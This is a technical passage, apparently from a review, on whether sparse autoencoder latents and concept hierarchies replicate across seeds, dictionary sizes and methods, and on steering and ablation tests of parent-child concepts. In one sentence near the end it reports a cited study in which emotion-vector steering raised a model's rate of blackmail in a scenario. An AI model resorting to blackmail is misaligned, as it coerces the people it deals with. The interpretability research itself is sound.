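If a hierarchy belongs to the network, an analyst should find it again with a second SAE trained on the same activations, a larger dictionary, or a method that needs no SAE. Psychologists check this kind of reliability before they consider validity, because a test that gives the same person a different score every week cannot be measuring a lasting trait. But high reliability proves little by itself. If Korznikov and colleagues had frozen two decoders at the same random vectors, the dictionaries would have been identical whatever the network had learned.

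### How many latents recur

SAE training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. Because latents have no fixed order, the researchers paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

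In an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of latents were shared between seeds. In SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, 42 per cent were shared. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in one SAE had no close match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A concept that is missing from one SAE may therefore still be in the network.

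The 30 per cent figure comes from one large TopK SAE and does not hold for SAEs in general. Overlap between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active, and rose when they trained for longer. SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2 found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared.

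Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that much better agreement is possible. Their score is the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries with m latents each:

PW-MCC = (1/m) × largest possible sum of |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)| over the m pairs

Here dᵢ and d′ⱼ are decoder vectors from the two runs. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, the score was about 0.80. But the researchers tried a range of settings for each of seven SAE designs and kept those with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is achievable with careful tuning but shouldn't be expected by default. The score is also an average, so it doesn't show how agreement varies across latents. A score of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a partner with a cosine of 0.80, or that 70 per cent have an exact partner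 and the rest have partners with a cosine of 0.33.

In this study, TopK SAEs agreed better than SAEs with an ordinary penalty, the reverse of Paulo and Belrose's ranking. Tuning may explain part of the difference. The score also weights rare and common latents equally, and the ordinary SAEs had many rare latents that agreed poorly.

Even among TopK latents, the average cosine rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. Pairs with more similar vectors also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of the two latents' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and at 1.7 for those below about 0.11.

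Latents can be correct even when runs agree poorly. Song and colleagues also trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The dictionaries scored 0.95 for matching the true features but only 0.77 for matching each other, because several latents could represent the same feature and each run learned a different selection.

### How many arrows recur

An arrow from parent to child can recur only if both latents do. If 30 per cent of latents recur, and the two latents joined by an arrow do so independently, both recur for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of arrows. On the same assumptions, all three latents in a chain recur in 2.7 per cent of cases.

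The assumption that a parent and its child recur independently is a strong one. If a share p of parents and a share c of children recur, the share of arrows whose parent and child both recur can be anywhere from p + c − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and c. If 30 per cent of each recur, the range is 0 to 30 per cent. Parents are usually more common than their children, so they probably recur more often. If 90 per cent of parents and 50 per cent of children recurred, the range would be 40 to 50 per cent.

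Latents in other SAEs also recur at much higher rates to begin with. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average was about 75 per cent. If the two latents joined by an arrow recurred independently at that rate, another SAE would contain both ends of about 56 per cent of the arrows. Few latents were close to the average, though. About half recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about a tenth in 5 per cent or fewer. How much of a hierarchy recurs therefore depends heavily on whether its arrows join stable latents to each other.

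These figures are upper limits, because each arrow must also pass the coverage test again. If 56 per cent of arrows keep both ends and 80 per cent of those pass the test, about 45 per cent of the original arrows remain.

Runs can have similar numbers of latents and arrows but share few of the same arrows, so comparing counts can't replace this check. Grandien and colleagues report such counts averaged over three runs, but two graphs with 3,000 arrows each could have just 270 in common. A dictionary of 6,140 latents has about 37.7 million ordered pairs, so two random graphs of that size would share 3,000²/37.7 million, or about 0.24 arrows, on average. An overlap of 270 would be far beyond chance, but 91 per cent of the arrows would still change with the seed. An analyst should report both the share of arrows that recur and the comparison with chance, preferably using random graphs in which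 each parent keeps its number of children.

The nearest published test, in Li's (2026) *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined a different kind of connection, which is how strongly latents at one layer of Pythia-70M influence latents at the next. Li trained SAEs from six seeds and measured how much of one seed's graph of these influences, measured by squared strength, could be rebuilt from another's. Pairing latents one to one rebuilt 22 per cent. Describing each latent as a combination of a few latents from the other seed rebuilt 57 per cent, and random combinations of the same size always did worse. Much of the graph was therefore present in both seeds but divided differently among the latents.

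The result also depended on which latents were active. Li could rebuild 85 per cent of the connections among the first seed's active latents from all the latents in the second seed, but only 47 per cent from the second seed's active latents. Restoring the tenth of the inactive latents that were closest to becoming active recovered 73 per cent of that drop. Coverage has the same weakness. If an SAE keeps 32 latents on each input and "bird" is the 33rd strongest, coverage treats it as absent, although a slightly different run might have kept it.

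### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

When a latent does not recur across seeds, the network may still represent the same information in the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder vectors of these unstable latents were concentrated in fewer directions than those of stable ones. The main directions calculated from one seed's unstable latents described another seed's unstable latents almost as well as the ones they were calculated from.

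Rotation causes the same problem in factor analysis, where two studies can find the same space but choose different axes for it. To show that this can also happen in an SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 features in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs reproduced the plane much better than chance. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

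Subspaces from two seeds can overlap by chance. Any subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions captures about 60 per cent of the squared length of random vectors, so an overlap of that size would not be evidence that the seeds agree.

Even perfect agreement on the subspace would not establish a hierarchy. If absorption occurs in one seed but not in another, the "bird" and "owl" latents can span the same plane in both runs, while coverage is 100 per cent in one and zero in the other. The arrow from bird to owl would then fail to replicate, even though both runs show that the network represents birds and owls in this plane.

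The stable and unstable latents also differed in content. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of automated descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those of stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases. Tests on families of spellings, such as words beginning with "st" among those beginning with "s", may therefore underestimate how well hierarchies of meaning would replicate. Removing unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones.

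When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still got high automated interpretability scores. This makes stability more useful than those scores. An untrained network is also a useful control when testing whether arrows recur.

### Agreement between random dictionaries

Any method that picks the best partner for each latent will find some agreement even between random dictionaries. Among 16,384 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given vector has an average cosine similarity of about 0.14 with it. This average is higher in fewer dimensions.

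Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives this baseline mathematically and expresses agreement between seeds as a multiple of it. For a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113 and has 128-dimensional activations, TopK SAEs ended with an average best cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. The random value was therefore about 0.30. On Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. These multiples do not show that the Pythia dictionaries agreed better, because a perfect score in the first case would be only 1/0.30 = 3.3 times random. A corrected score avoids the problem:

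(observed − random) / (1 − random) = (0.73 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.61

It is 0 at the random level and 1 for identical dictionaries.

Liu found that reconstruction of the small transformer's activations stopped improving within 20 passes through the data. Agreement between the dictionaries was then no better than for random ones, but it kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Restarting inactive latents, a common technique, also produced a brief peak in agreement of 0.888 at the tenth pass. A researcher who stopped there would have reported excellent reliability when the training procedure had caused the high score.

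*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same problem in runs with limited computing power. Reconstruction looked finished while decoder similarity was still within 1.5 per cent of the random level. Longer training improved the agreement between decoder vectors, but agreement about when latents are active lagged behind. This lag matters for hierarchies because coverage depends on when latents are active. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 per cent.

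Part of the disagreement probably comes from the encoder, which calculates all the strengths in a single step. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a procedure that searches for the best strengths separately on every input. Compared with the average of six SAE designs, agreement between seeds improved by 17.6 per cent for the dictionary and 35.9 per cent for the strengths. The network was the same, so the gain came from the method.

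### Congruence and Procrustes rotation

Factor analysts have used the same cosine since the 1950s, under the name of Tucker's congruence coefficient. If x and y are the loadings of the same tests on factors from two studies, then

φ = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / √((x₁² + x₂² + …)(y₁² + y₂² + …))

By a common rule of thumb, two factors are practically the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.95, and fairly similar from 0.85. The SAE studies use a much looser threshold of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. In the earlier example of absorption, the "owl" latent had a cosine of 0.89 with the bird direction, so this threshold could pair the parent (bird) in one run with the child (owl) in another. A test of arrows needs a stricter threshold, as well as a check that paired latents are active on the same inputs.

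The congruence coefficient can be high for factors that have little in common, because it doesn't subtract the average loading. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 on one factor and 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 on another have a correlation of −1 but a congruence of 0.74/1.26 = 0.59, because all the loadings are positive. Decoder vectors that all point partly in the direction of the average activation would look similar for the same reason.

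Procrustes rotation flatters agreement much more. The name comes from a robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit them to his bed. The method takes two tables of loadings, A and B, and finds the rotation Q that minimises

‖A − BQ‖²

The analyst then calculates the congruence between A and BQ. This is reasonable when the axes are arbitrary, as when someone compares two networks. But the rotation has already made the tables as similar as possible, so a high congruence is partly a result of the fitting.

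This is a bigger problem for hierarchies, because the rotation can remove the difference being studied. In the earlier example, four tests had loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0 on a verbal factor, and a rotation produced a general factor on which all four had loadings of 0.57. The congruence between these two factors is 0.71. After a Procrustes rotation of the full solutions, it is 1.00, although only one of the original solutions has a general factor.

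How much fitting a rotation inflates the similarity between two sets of vectors depends on the number of vectors. Any two sets of perpendicular vectors of equal length can be rotated onto each other exactly. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so 100 random concept vectors would match another random 100 almost perfectly after rotation. With 16,384 random latents in 768 dimensions and an arbitrary pairing, the best rotation raises the average cosine only from 0 to about 0.18. Fitting the rotation on some concepts and testing it on others removes this inflation. Two SAEs trained on the same layer share the same coordinates, so they need no rotation.

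Starting SAEs from the same seed can also inflate the agreement between them. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect this partly explains why earlier work succeeded in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

A hierarchy might also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 latents by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A latent that improves reconstruction contains information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve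 reconstruction.

Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. A hierarchical link between two concepts can therefore be missing from a small SAE because it has too few latents to represent both.

Some of the other latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, whereas a tree would require each to refine a single broader latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe every coloured shape by activating two at a time, one for colour and one for shape. With nine latents, a dictionary can give each combination its own latent, so that only one is active at a time. The "blue square" latent then has two equally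 good parents, "blue" and "square", and the larger dictionary need not contain either. The linked SAEs of Luo and colleagues assign each latent at most one parent, so they would have to omit one of these relations.

To test whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of the first. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors. The parts also relate to the whole in different ways, since "scientist" is a category Einstein belongs to, while Germany is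 the country where he was born.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger dictionaries are more reliable. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, quadrupling the dictionary to about 65,500 latents reduced the share of unstable latents from 22 to 9 per cent at one layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent at one layer of Pythia-160M. Their matching rule lets several latents have the same partner, and a larger dictionary offers more candidates, which may account for some of the improvement in GPT-2.

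No single size is clearly right, so an analyst should build the graph at two or three sizes and report which arrows appear at every size. If a child splits into several nodes at a larger size, its arrow should still count as long as those nodes together are active on the same inputs as the original child.

### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

Repeating an analysis with other seeds and sizes cannot expose an error that every SAE makes, so the analyst needs methods that fail in different ways. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait–multimethod matrix. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measurements of different traits do, even when those come from the same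 method (discriminant validity).

In the following invented example, the traits are two parent–child relations, bird–owl and tool–hammer. An analyst has 60 networks, trained on different mixtures of text, and scores the strength of both relations in each by three methods:

- The SAE score is the coverage of the child latent by the parent latent.
- The probe score is how well a classifier for the parent, trained on its other children, recognises the child.
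- The weight score comes from the vectors that the network uses to choose output words. It measures how far the child's words extend along the direction of the parent's other words.

The table gives correlations across the 60 networks, with reliabilities in brackets. Each reliability comes from repeating a method with a new seed, new texts or a new list of words.

| | SAE, owl | SAE, hammer | Probe, owl | Probe, hammer | Weights, owl | Weights, hammer |
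|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, owl | (0.80) | | | | | |
| SAE, hammer | 0.30 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Probe, owl | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.90) | | | |
| Probe, hammer | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.90) | | |
| Weights, owl | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.20 | (0.95) | |
| Weights, hammer | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.95) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, restates Campbell and Fiske's criteria for reading it. The reliabilities should be the highest values, as they are here. Correlations between different methods measuring the same relation (0.50 to 0.65 here) should be higher than correlations between different relations, whether those are measured by different methods (0.10 to 0.20) or by the same method (0.30 to 0.35). In this example, the three methods appear to measure something specific to each relation.

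Averaging each kind of correlation makes it easy to compare this result with two less favourable ones:

| Correlation between | Specific relations | Driven by the method | Driven by something general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, same method repeated | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Same relation, different methods | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Different relations, same method | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Different relations, different methods | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

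In the method-driven case, a network with high coverage for owls also has high coverage for hammers, but the probe and the weights do not confirm either result. This could happen if the SAEs trained on some networks have very active latents, which raise the coverage of every pair. Repeating the SAE analysis with more seeds would only make the result look more solid, since the reliability is 0.88 in all three cases.

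In the last case, the methods agree on something that is not specific to either relation, perhaps because better-trained networks score higher on everything. To check whether this has anything to do with hierarchy, the analyst could add a pair such as owl and forest, which are related but not parent and child. If scores for that pair correlate with the rest just as strongly, the methods are not measuring hierarchy.

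In the standard model of measurement error, the correlation between two methods cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the SAE and the probe, this limit is √(0.80 × 0.90) = 0.85. If the SAE's reliability were 0.30, the limit would be 0.52. A low correlation with an unreliable SAE is therefore weak evidence against a relation.

Most researchers study one network, so they cannot correlate scores across 60 networks. They could instead correlate scores across several hundred pairs of concepts. Each method would score every pair on two traits, inclusion and mere relatedness. The inclusion scores from different methods should correlate more strongly with each other than with the relatedness scores.

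### Which cells have results

*Case Study* sets up such a matrix for single SAE features to compare two seeds, probing and weight analysis. It fills in only the comparison between seeds, where agreement is low to moderate for most features and higher for strong ones. There is even less evidence for parent–child relations.

| Comparison | Single concepts | Parent–child relations |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with another seed | Paulo and Belrose; Song and colleagues; Gerasimov and colleagues; Liu | Numbers of arrows, but not whether the same ones recur |
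| SAE with another size | Leask and colleagues | Links between sizes, but no independent check of them |
| SAE with probe | Performance on tasks | One study, with probes trained on the latents' own activity |
| Probe with concept vectors | Not part of the matrix in *Case Study* | One study of mathematical structures, where the two disagreed |
| SAE with weight analysis | None known | None known |

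Some of these entries are weaker evidence than they appear. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares classifiers built from SAE latents with ordinary probes and finds no advantage for the latents in standard tasks. This does not show whether the two methods identify the same concept, because they can perform equally well while relying on different information. In Cao and colleagues' study, the probes for parent–child pairs were not independent of the SAE.

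Gangloff's study of mathematical structures comes closest to a real comparison between methods. A probe and ordinary concept vectors from the same networks produced different results for which objects belong to which structure.

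## Intervening on parents and children

An SAE, a probe and a concept vector could all place owls under birds without showing that the network uses this hierarchy. These methods only observe activations, and a text about birds can strengthen both concepts. An intervention changes an activation while the network is running but keeps the text the same, so if strengthening "bird" makes owl words more likely, the text cannot be the reason.

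### Adding and removing a direction

The most common intervention is steering, which adds a direction to the activation at one layer and lets the later layers continue from there:

a′ = a + αnu

Here u is a vector of length one, n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the intensity. An intensity of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. To steer with an SAE latent, researchers use its decoder vector as u and often replace n with the latent's highest strength.

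Removing a direction, or ablation, subtracts however far the activation extends along it:

a′ = a − (u·a)u

Suppose birds in general have the activation (1, 0) and owls have (1, 0.5). Removing the bird direction from an owl activation leaves (0, 0.5), the part that distinguishes owls from other birds. Removing the complete owl direction leaves (0, 0), so it removes the bird content too. To remove only what is specific to owls, an analyst has to remove the refinement direction, (0, 1), which leaves (1, 0).

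Switching off a latent can have a different effect from removing a direction. Under absorption, a "bird" latent can take over a share t of the animal content without changing the reconstruction. Switching off the "animal" latent on a bird text then removes only 1 − t of that content, and none of it if absorption is complete. Removing the animal direction from the whole activation removes all of it, whichever latent supplied it. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents an SAE designed to undo absorption. Each latent can have no parent, one parent or several, and training moves parent-like content out of the child's decoder vector and back to the parents. The move itself leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but it changes the effect of switching off the child or a parent.

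### What each structure predicts

Let y be how strongly the network favours "yes" when asked whether an owl is a bird. Suppose the parent, "bird", affects y directly with weight g. It also strengthens the child, "owl", by β, and "owl" affects y with weight s. Removing one unit of the parent changes y by

−(g + sβ)

If the analyst restores "owl" to its original value at a later layer, the change is only −g. Restoring the child should therefore undo the whole effect in a higher-order structure, where g is zero, and none of it in a bifactor structure, where β is zero. If removing the parent lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 2.0, but by only 0.3 once the child is restored, 85 per cent of the effect went through the child.

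The analyst has to restore every child that carries the effect. If part of the effect goes through "bird of prey" and the analyst restores only "owl", that part will look like a direct effect of "bird".

A third possibility is a flat structure, in which the network has separate features for owls, hawks and other kinds of bird but none for birds in general. An analyst can still compute a concept vector for "bird", which will be roughly the average of the vectors for each kind. If there are four kinds with perpendicular vectors of length one, adding one unit along their average direction raises each of them by 1/√4 = 0.5. The intervention therefore seems to raise a parent and all its children, although the network has no parent feature. To avoid this, the analyst can leave owls out when computing the bird vector and then test whether adding it affects owls, which it should not do if the structure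 is flat.

The table gives the predictions for a text about owls. The bird vector is computed from other birds. "Owl or hawk?" stands for any question that depends on the kind of bird.

| Intervention | Higher-order | Bifactor | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "bird", hold "owl" fixed | No change | "Is it a bird?" suffers, "Owl or hawk?" does not | No change |
| Remove "bird", let "owl" respond | Both answers suffer | "Is it a bird?" suffers, "Owl or hawk?" does not | No change |
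| Remove "owl", keep "bird" | Both answers suffer | Only "Owl or hawk?" suffers | Both answers suffer |
| Raise "bird" | Kinds of bird rise according to their links with it; fish do not | All kinds of bird rise about equally; fish do not | Owls do not rise |
| Exchange "bird" for "fish" | "Can it fly?" changes, "Is it an animal?" does not | The same | The same |

The test in the second row is enough to distinguish all three structures. But if the parent acts both directly and through the child, that test makes both answers worse, as it would in a higher-order structure. The test in the first row would then reveal the parent's direct effect.

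Exchanging the bird vector for the fish vector should leave the answer to "Is it an animal?" unchanged in every column, because even a flat network can have learned separately that birds and fish are animals. The exchange is still a useful check on the vectors. If the bird vector is (1, 0.5) and the fish vector is (1, −0.5), where the first number is the animal content, then subtracting the bird vector from a bird activation of (1, 0.5) and adding the fish vector gives (1, −0.5), so the animal content stays the same. If the answer changes, the vectors or their strengths are probably wrong. Exchanging "bird" for "hammer" should change the answer, which would show that the question can detect a change.

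### Controls

A strong enough push in any direction will change what a network writes. A steering experiment therefore needs several comparisons:

- Random directions of the same length show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network.
- Siblings show whether the effect stays where it should. Raising "owl" should not raise "hawk".
- Unrelated concepts show whether everything rises together.
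- A range of strengths, in both directions, shows whether the effect grows steadily and reverses when the analyst subtracts the vector.
- A measure of damage shows whether the text is still coherent. One such measure is how improbable the unmodified network finds it.

Trying many strengths and reporting the best one inflates the result, even for a random direction. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, avoid this by choosing the strength on five instructions and testing it on five others. A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the steering score is the harmonic mean:

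3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An unreadable text that is full of the concept might get ratings of 2, 2 and 0. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean would be 0.

Averages over prompts can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the effect of steering varies between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Reporting the share of prompts on which the output changed as predicted would reveal this variation.

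### Steering towards a mathematical parent

Gangloff applied most of these controls to 12 parent–child pairs of mathematical concepts, in reasoning models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. While a model continued a text about the child, Gangloff added or subtracted the parent's concept vector at 15 intensities from 0.005 to 2. The model then reread the resulting text without steering. Gangloff projected the average activation from this rereading onto the parent's vector, and used this readout to check whether the text had moved towards the parent.

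The readout followed the steering only within a narrow range of intensities. In the larger model, the range was 0.15 to 0.55. In the smaller one, it was 0.24 to 0.55 for subtracting and 0.36 to 0.55 for adding. Damage was already noticeable at the top of the range, where the average log-probability per token had fallen by about 0.25 in the larger model and 0.5 in the smaller one. A fall of 0.5 makes each token about 1.6 times less probable.

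At strengths of 1.3 and above, the text was incoherent, and subtracting the parent raised the parent's readout by 28 to 209 standard deviations. The readouts of other concepts rose too, and at 1.3 the parent ranked only 62nd to 68th among 136 concepts. Testing only a single large strength would therefore have shown a very large effect that had little to do with the parent.

Within the window, the wording changed much less than the readout. At an intensity of 0.55, adding the parent in the smaller model raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.33. On prompts that involved no particular concept, such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the name almost never appeared, with or without steering.

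Gangloff also had another language model judge which of two texts, one steered and one not, was more about the parent. To check the judge, Gangloff inserted real sentences about the parent into unsteered texts. The net score is the probability of choosing the altered text minus the probability of choosing the original.

| Change to texts on prompts without a concept | Readout, in standard deviations | Judge's net score |
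|---|---|---|
| One inserted sentence that never names the parent | +0.15 | +0.33 |
| Steering at an intensity of 0.55 | +0.21 | 0.00 to +0.01 |

Steering thus moved the readout further than a real sentence did, but added no content that the judge could detect. The readout uses the same vector as the intervention, so a shift in the readout alone is weak evidence that steering worked. On texts about the child, however, the judge responded only to inserted sentences that named the parent, so its failure to detect steering in those texts is little evidence that steering had no effect.

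In the larger model, at an intensity of 0.36, subtracting the parent lowered its own readout by 0.29 and the child's by 0.22. Adding the parent raised its own readout by 0.20 and the child's by 0.05. If the parent worked through its child, subtracting it should lower the child's readout and adding it should raise it, but 12 pairs are too few to conclude much from the difference between the child's two responses.

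The other result concerns groups and monoids. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, so the group vector minus the monoid vector should be the refinement. Adding this difference to texts about monoids raised the "group" readout by 0.42 and lowered the "monoid" readout by 0.59. If the refinement were perpendicular to the parent, as the vector claim requires, the "monoid" readout should have stayed about the same. Other differences of this kind had little or no effect.

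Emotion vectors appear to have far stronger effects than the mathematical vectors. Gangloff cites *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a 2026 paper by Sofroniew and colleagues, in which steering at an intensity of 0.05 raised a model's rate of blackmail in one scenario from 22 to 72 per cent. At that intensity, the mathematical vectors did not change the readout. The models, layers and outcomes differ, so the comparison is rough.

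### Directions that read and directions that write

A direction that reveals a concept in the activations may not make the network write about that concept. Gangloff called the concept vector the reading vector and compared it with a writing vector, the direction that most raises the network's score for the concept's name. To find the writing vector, Gangloff measured how small changes at one layer affect the network's final state and averaged the effects over ordinary news articles.

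If the cosine between the two vectors is c, steering with the reading vector at intensity α moves the activation along the writing vector by αc. The median cosine for mathematical concepts was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one, about the same as for two unrelated directions. The reading vector would need 50 to 100 times the intensity of the writing vector to promote the name equally. To match a writing vector at intensity 0.1, it would need an intensity of 5 to 10, far above the 0.55 at which the window closes. For emotions, the average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09, so the factor was only 11 to 18.

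Gangloff then ranked all tokens by how much each direction raised their probability. The table shows the median rank of the concept's name, or of its first token if the name has several tokens.

| Direction added | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Writing vector | 1 | 1 |
| Reading vector, emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Reading vector, mathematical terms that are common words | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
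| Reading vector, other mathematical terms | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Random directions gave median ranks between 3,500 and 106,000. Among mathematical concepts, those with a higher cosine had a better rank. The correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of the rank was −0.75 in the smaller model and −0.85 in the larger one.

A failed intervention therefore does not show that the representation is absent. The probe on these same networks' activations showed that they could distinguish members of a structure from near misses, even though steering with the concept vectors did little. Later components may also compensate for a removed direction, or the network may use the concept only in some contexts. A failure is more informative if adding another direction at the same layer and strength does change the answer.

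Replacing the reading vector with the writing vector would not solve the problem. The writing vector is chosen to promote a word, so the vector for "ring" should promote that word in texts about jewellery as well as texts about algebra.

### Steering with SAE latents

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They compared automated interpretability scores with steering scores for 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in roughly 65 per cent of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and close to zero or negative among those with 520 or more.

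The researchers then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the network's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by 52.5 per cent over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero. An analyst who picks a "bird" and an "owl" latent by their labels may therefore pick two that barely affect the output. Selecting latents by their effect on separate prompts would make a negative result easier to interpret.

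The study tested single latents, as most steering studies do. Shen and colleagues report that adding or removing their SAE's latents works better than with ordinary SAEs, but they too tested the effect of each latent, not whether a parent affects its children. Grandien and colleagues use seven scores for hierarchies, none of which involves an intervention, and Cao and colleagues judge their parent–child pairs by activity and direction. Luo and colleagues replace parents with their children, but they do this as part of training, which makes parents and children more interchangeable.

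### Interventions on both levels

The most direct evidence comes from MLP neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, describe neuron activations as sums of a few recurring groups of neurons. In GPT-2 Large, they found one group for each day of the week. Some neurons belonged to all seven groups and others to only one. They gave the model the prompt "I think that", amplified either the shared neurons or the neurons exclusive to one day, and measured the change in the model's score for each day's name.

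| Neurons amplified | Change for the day itself | Change for other days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all seven days | +4.7 to +6.0 | Not applicable |
| Exclusive to one day | +0.5 to +4.5 | Negative in 40 of 42 cases |

This roughly matches a bifactor structure, in which a general part raises every child about equally and specific parts separate them. But the published results cover only the names of days, so they do not show whether the shared neurons also raise months or holidays. They also do not include a random group of neurons for comparison. Later layers might turn the general signal into signals for separate days, which would make the structure at least partly higher-order.

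Shafran and colleagues then tested parents and children on a larger scale, with 93 parents in Llama-3.1-8B and 67 in Gemma-2-2B. They steered with each parent and each child separately and recorded the words whose scores rose most. On average, the parent's top 50 words included 46 per cent of its children's top 10 words in Llama and 37 per cent in Gemma. With randomly chosen children, the figures were 5 per cent in Llama and zero in Gemma. Children of the same parent shared almost no top words, so they were not copies of each other.

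Some of this overlap comes from the method, which builds each parent as a weighted sum of child vectors. Suppose a parent is the average of four unrelated children, and each child raises ten words of its own by 4 points and no others. If effects add up, the parent raises all 40 words by 1 point. All 40 fit into its top 50, so the overlap is 100 per cent even though the parent represents no general concept. A better baseline would build parents from random groups of children by the same procedure and test them on those children. The relations also included parts and members, such as a tire and a car, so the result is not specific to kinds.

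Zhang intervened on families of WordNet nouns in Pythia-160M. Adding the parent's direction raised the score of the correct parent category, relative to alternatives, by a median of 0.0523, which increases the odds by about 5 per cent. Reversing the direction lowered the score by 0.0474, while a random direction lowered it by only 0.0003, so the effect was specific to the parent's direction. Removing that direction lowered the score by only 0.0086.

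However, the child's direction had exactly the same median effect as the parent's. A complete child vector contains the parent's content, so this result does not show that the two levels are the same. With the bird and owl vectors used earlier, pushing the activation along the owl vector moves it 0.89 times as far towards "bird" as pushing it equally along the bird vector. Zhang concludes that the result supports a direction shared by the family and not a separate parent, and that a finer test needs the child's direction with the parent's part removed. In a bifactor structure, that remainder should change the answer to "Owl or hawk?" but not the answer to "Is it a bird?"

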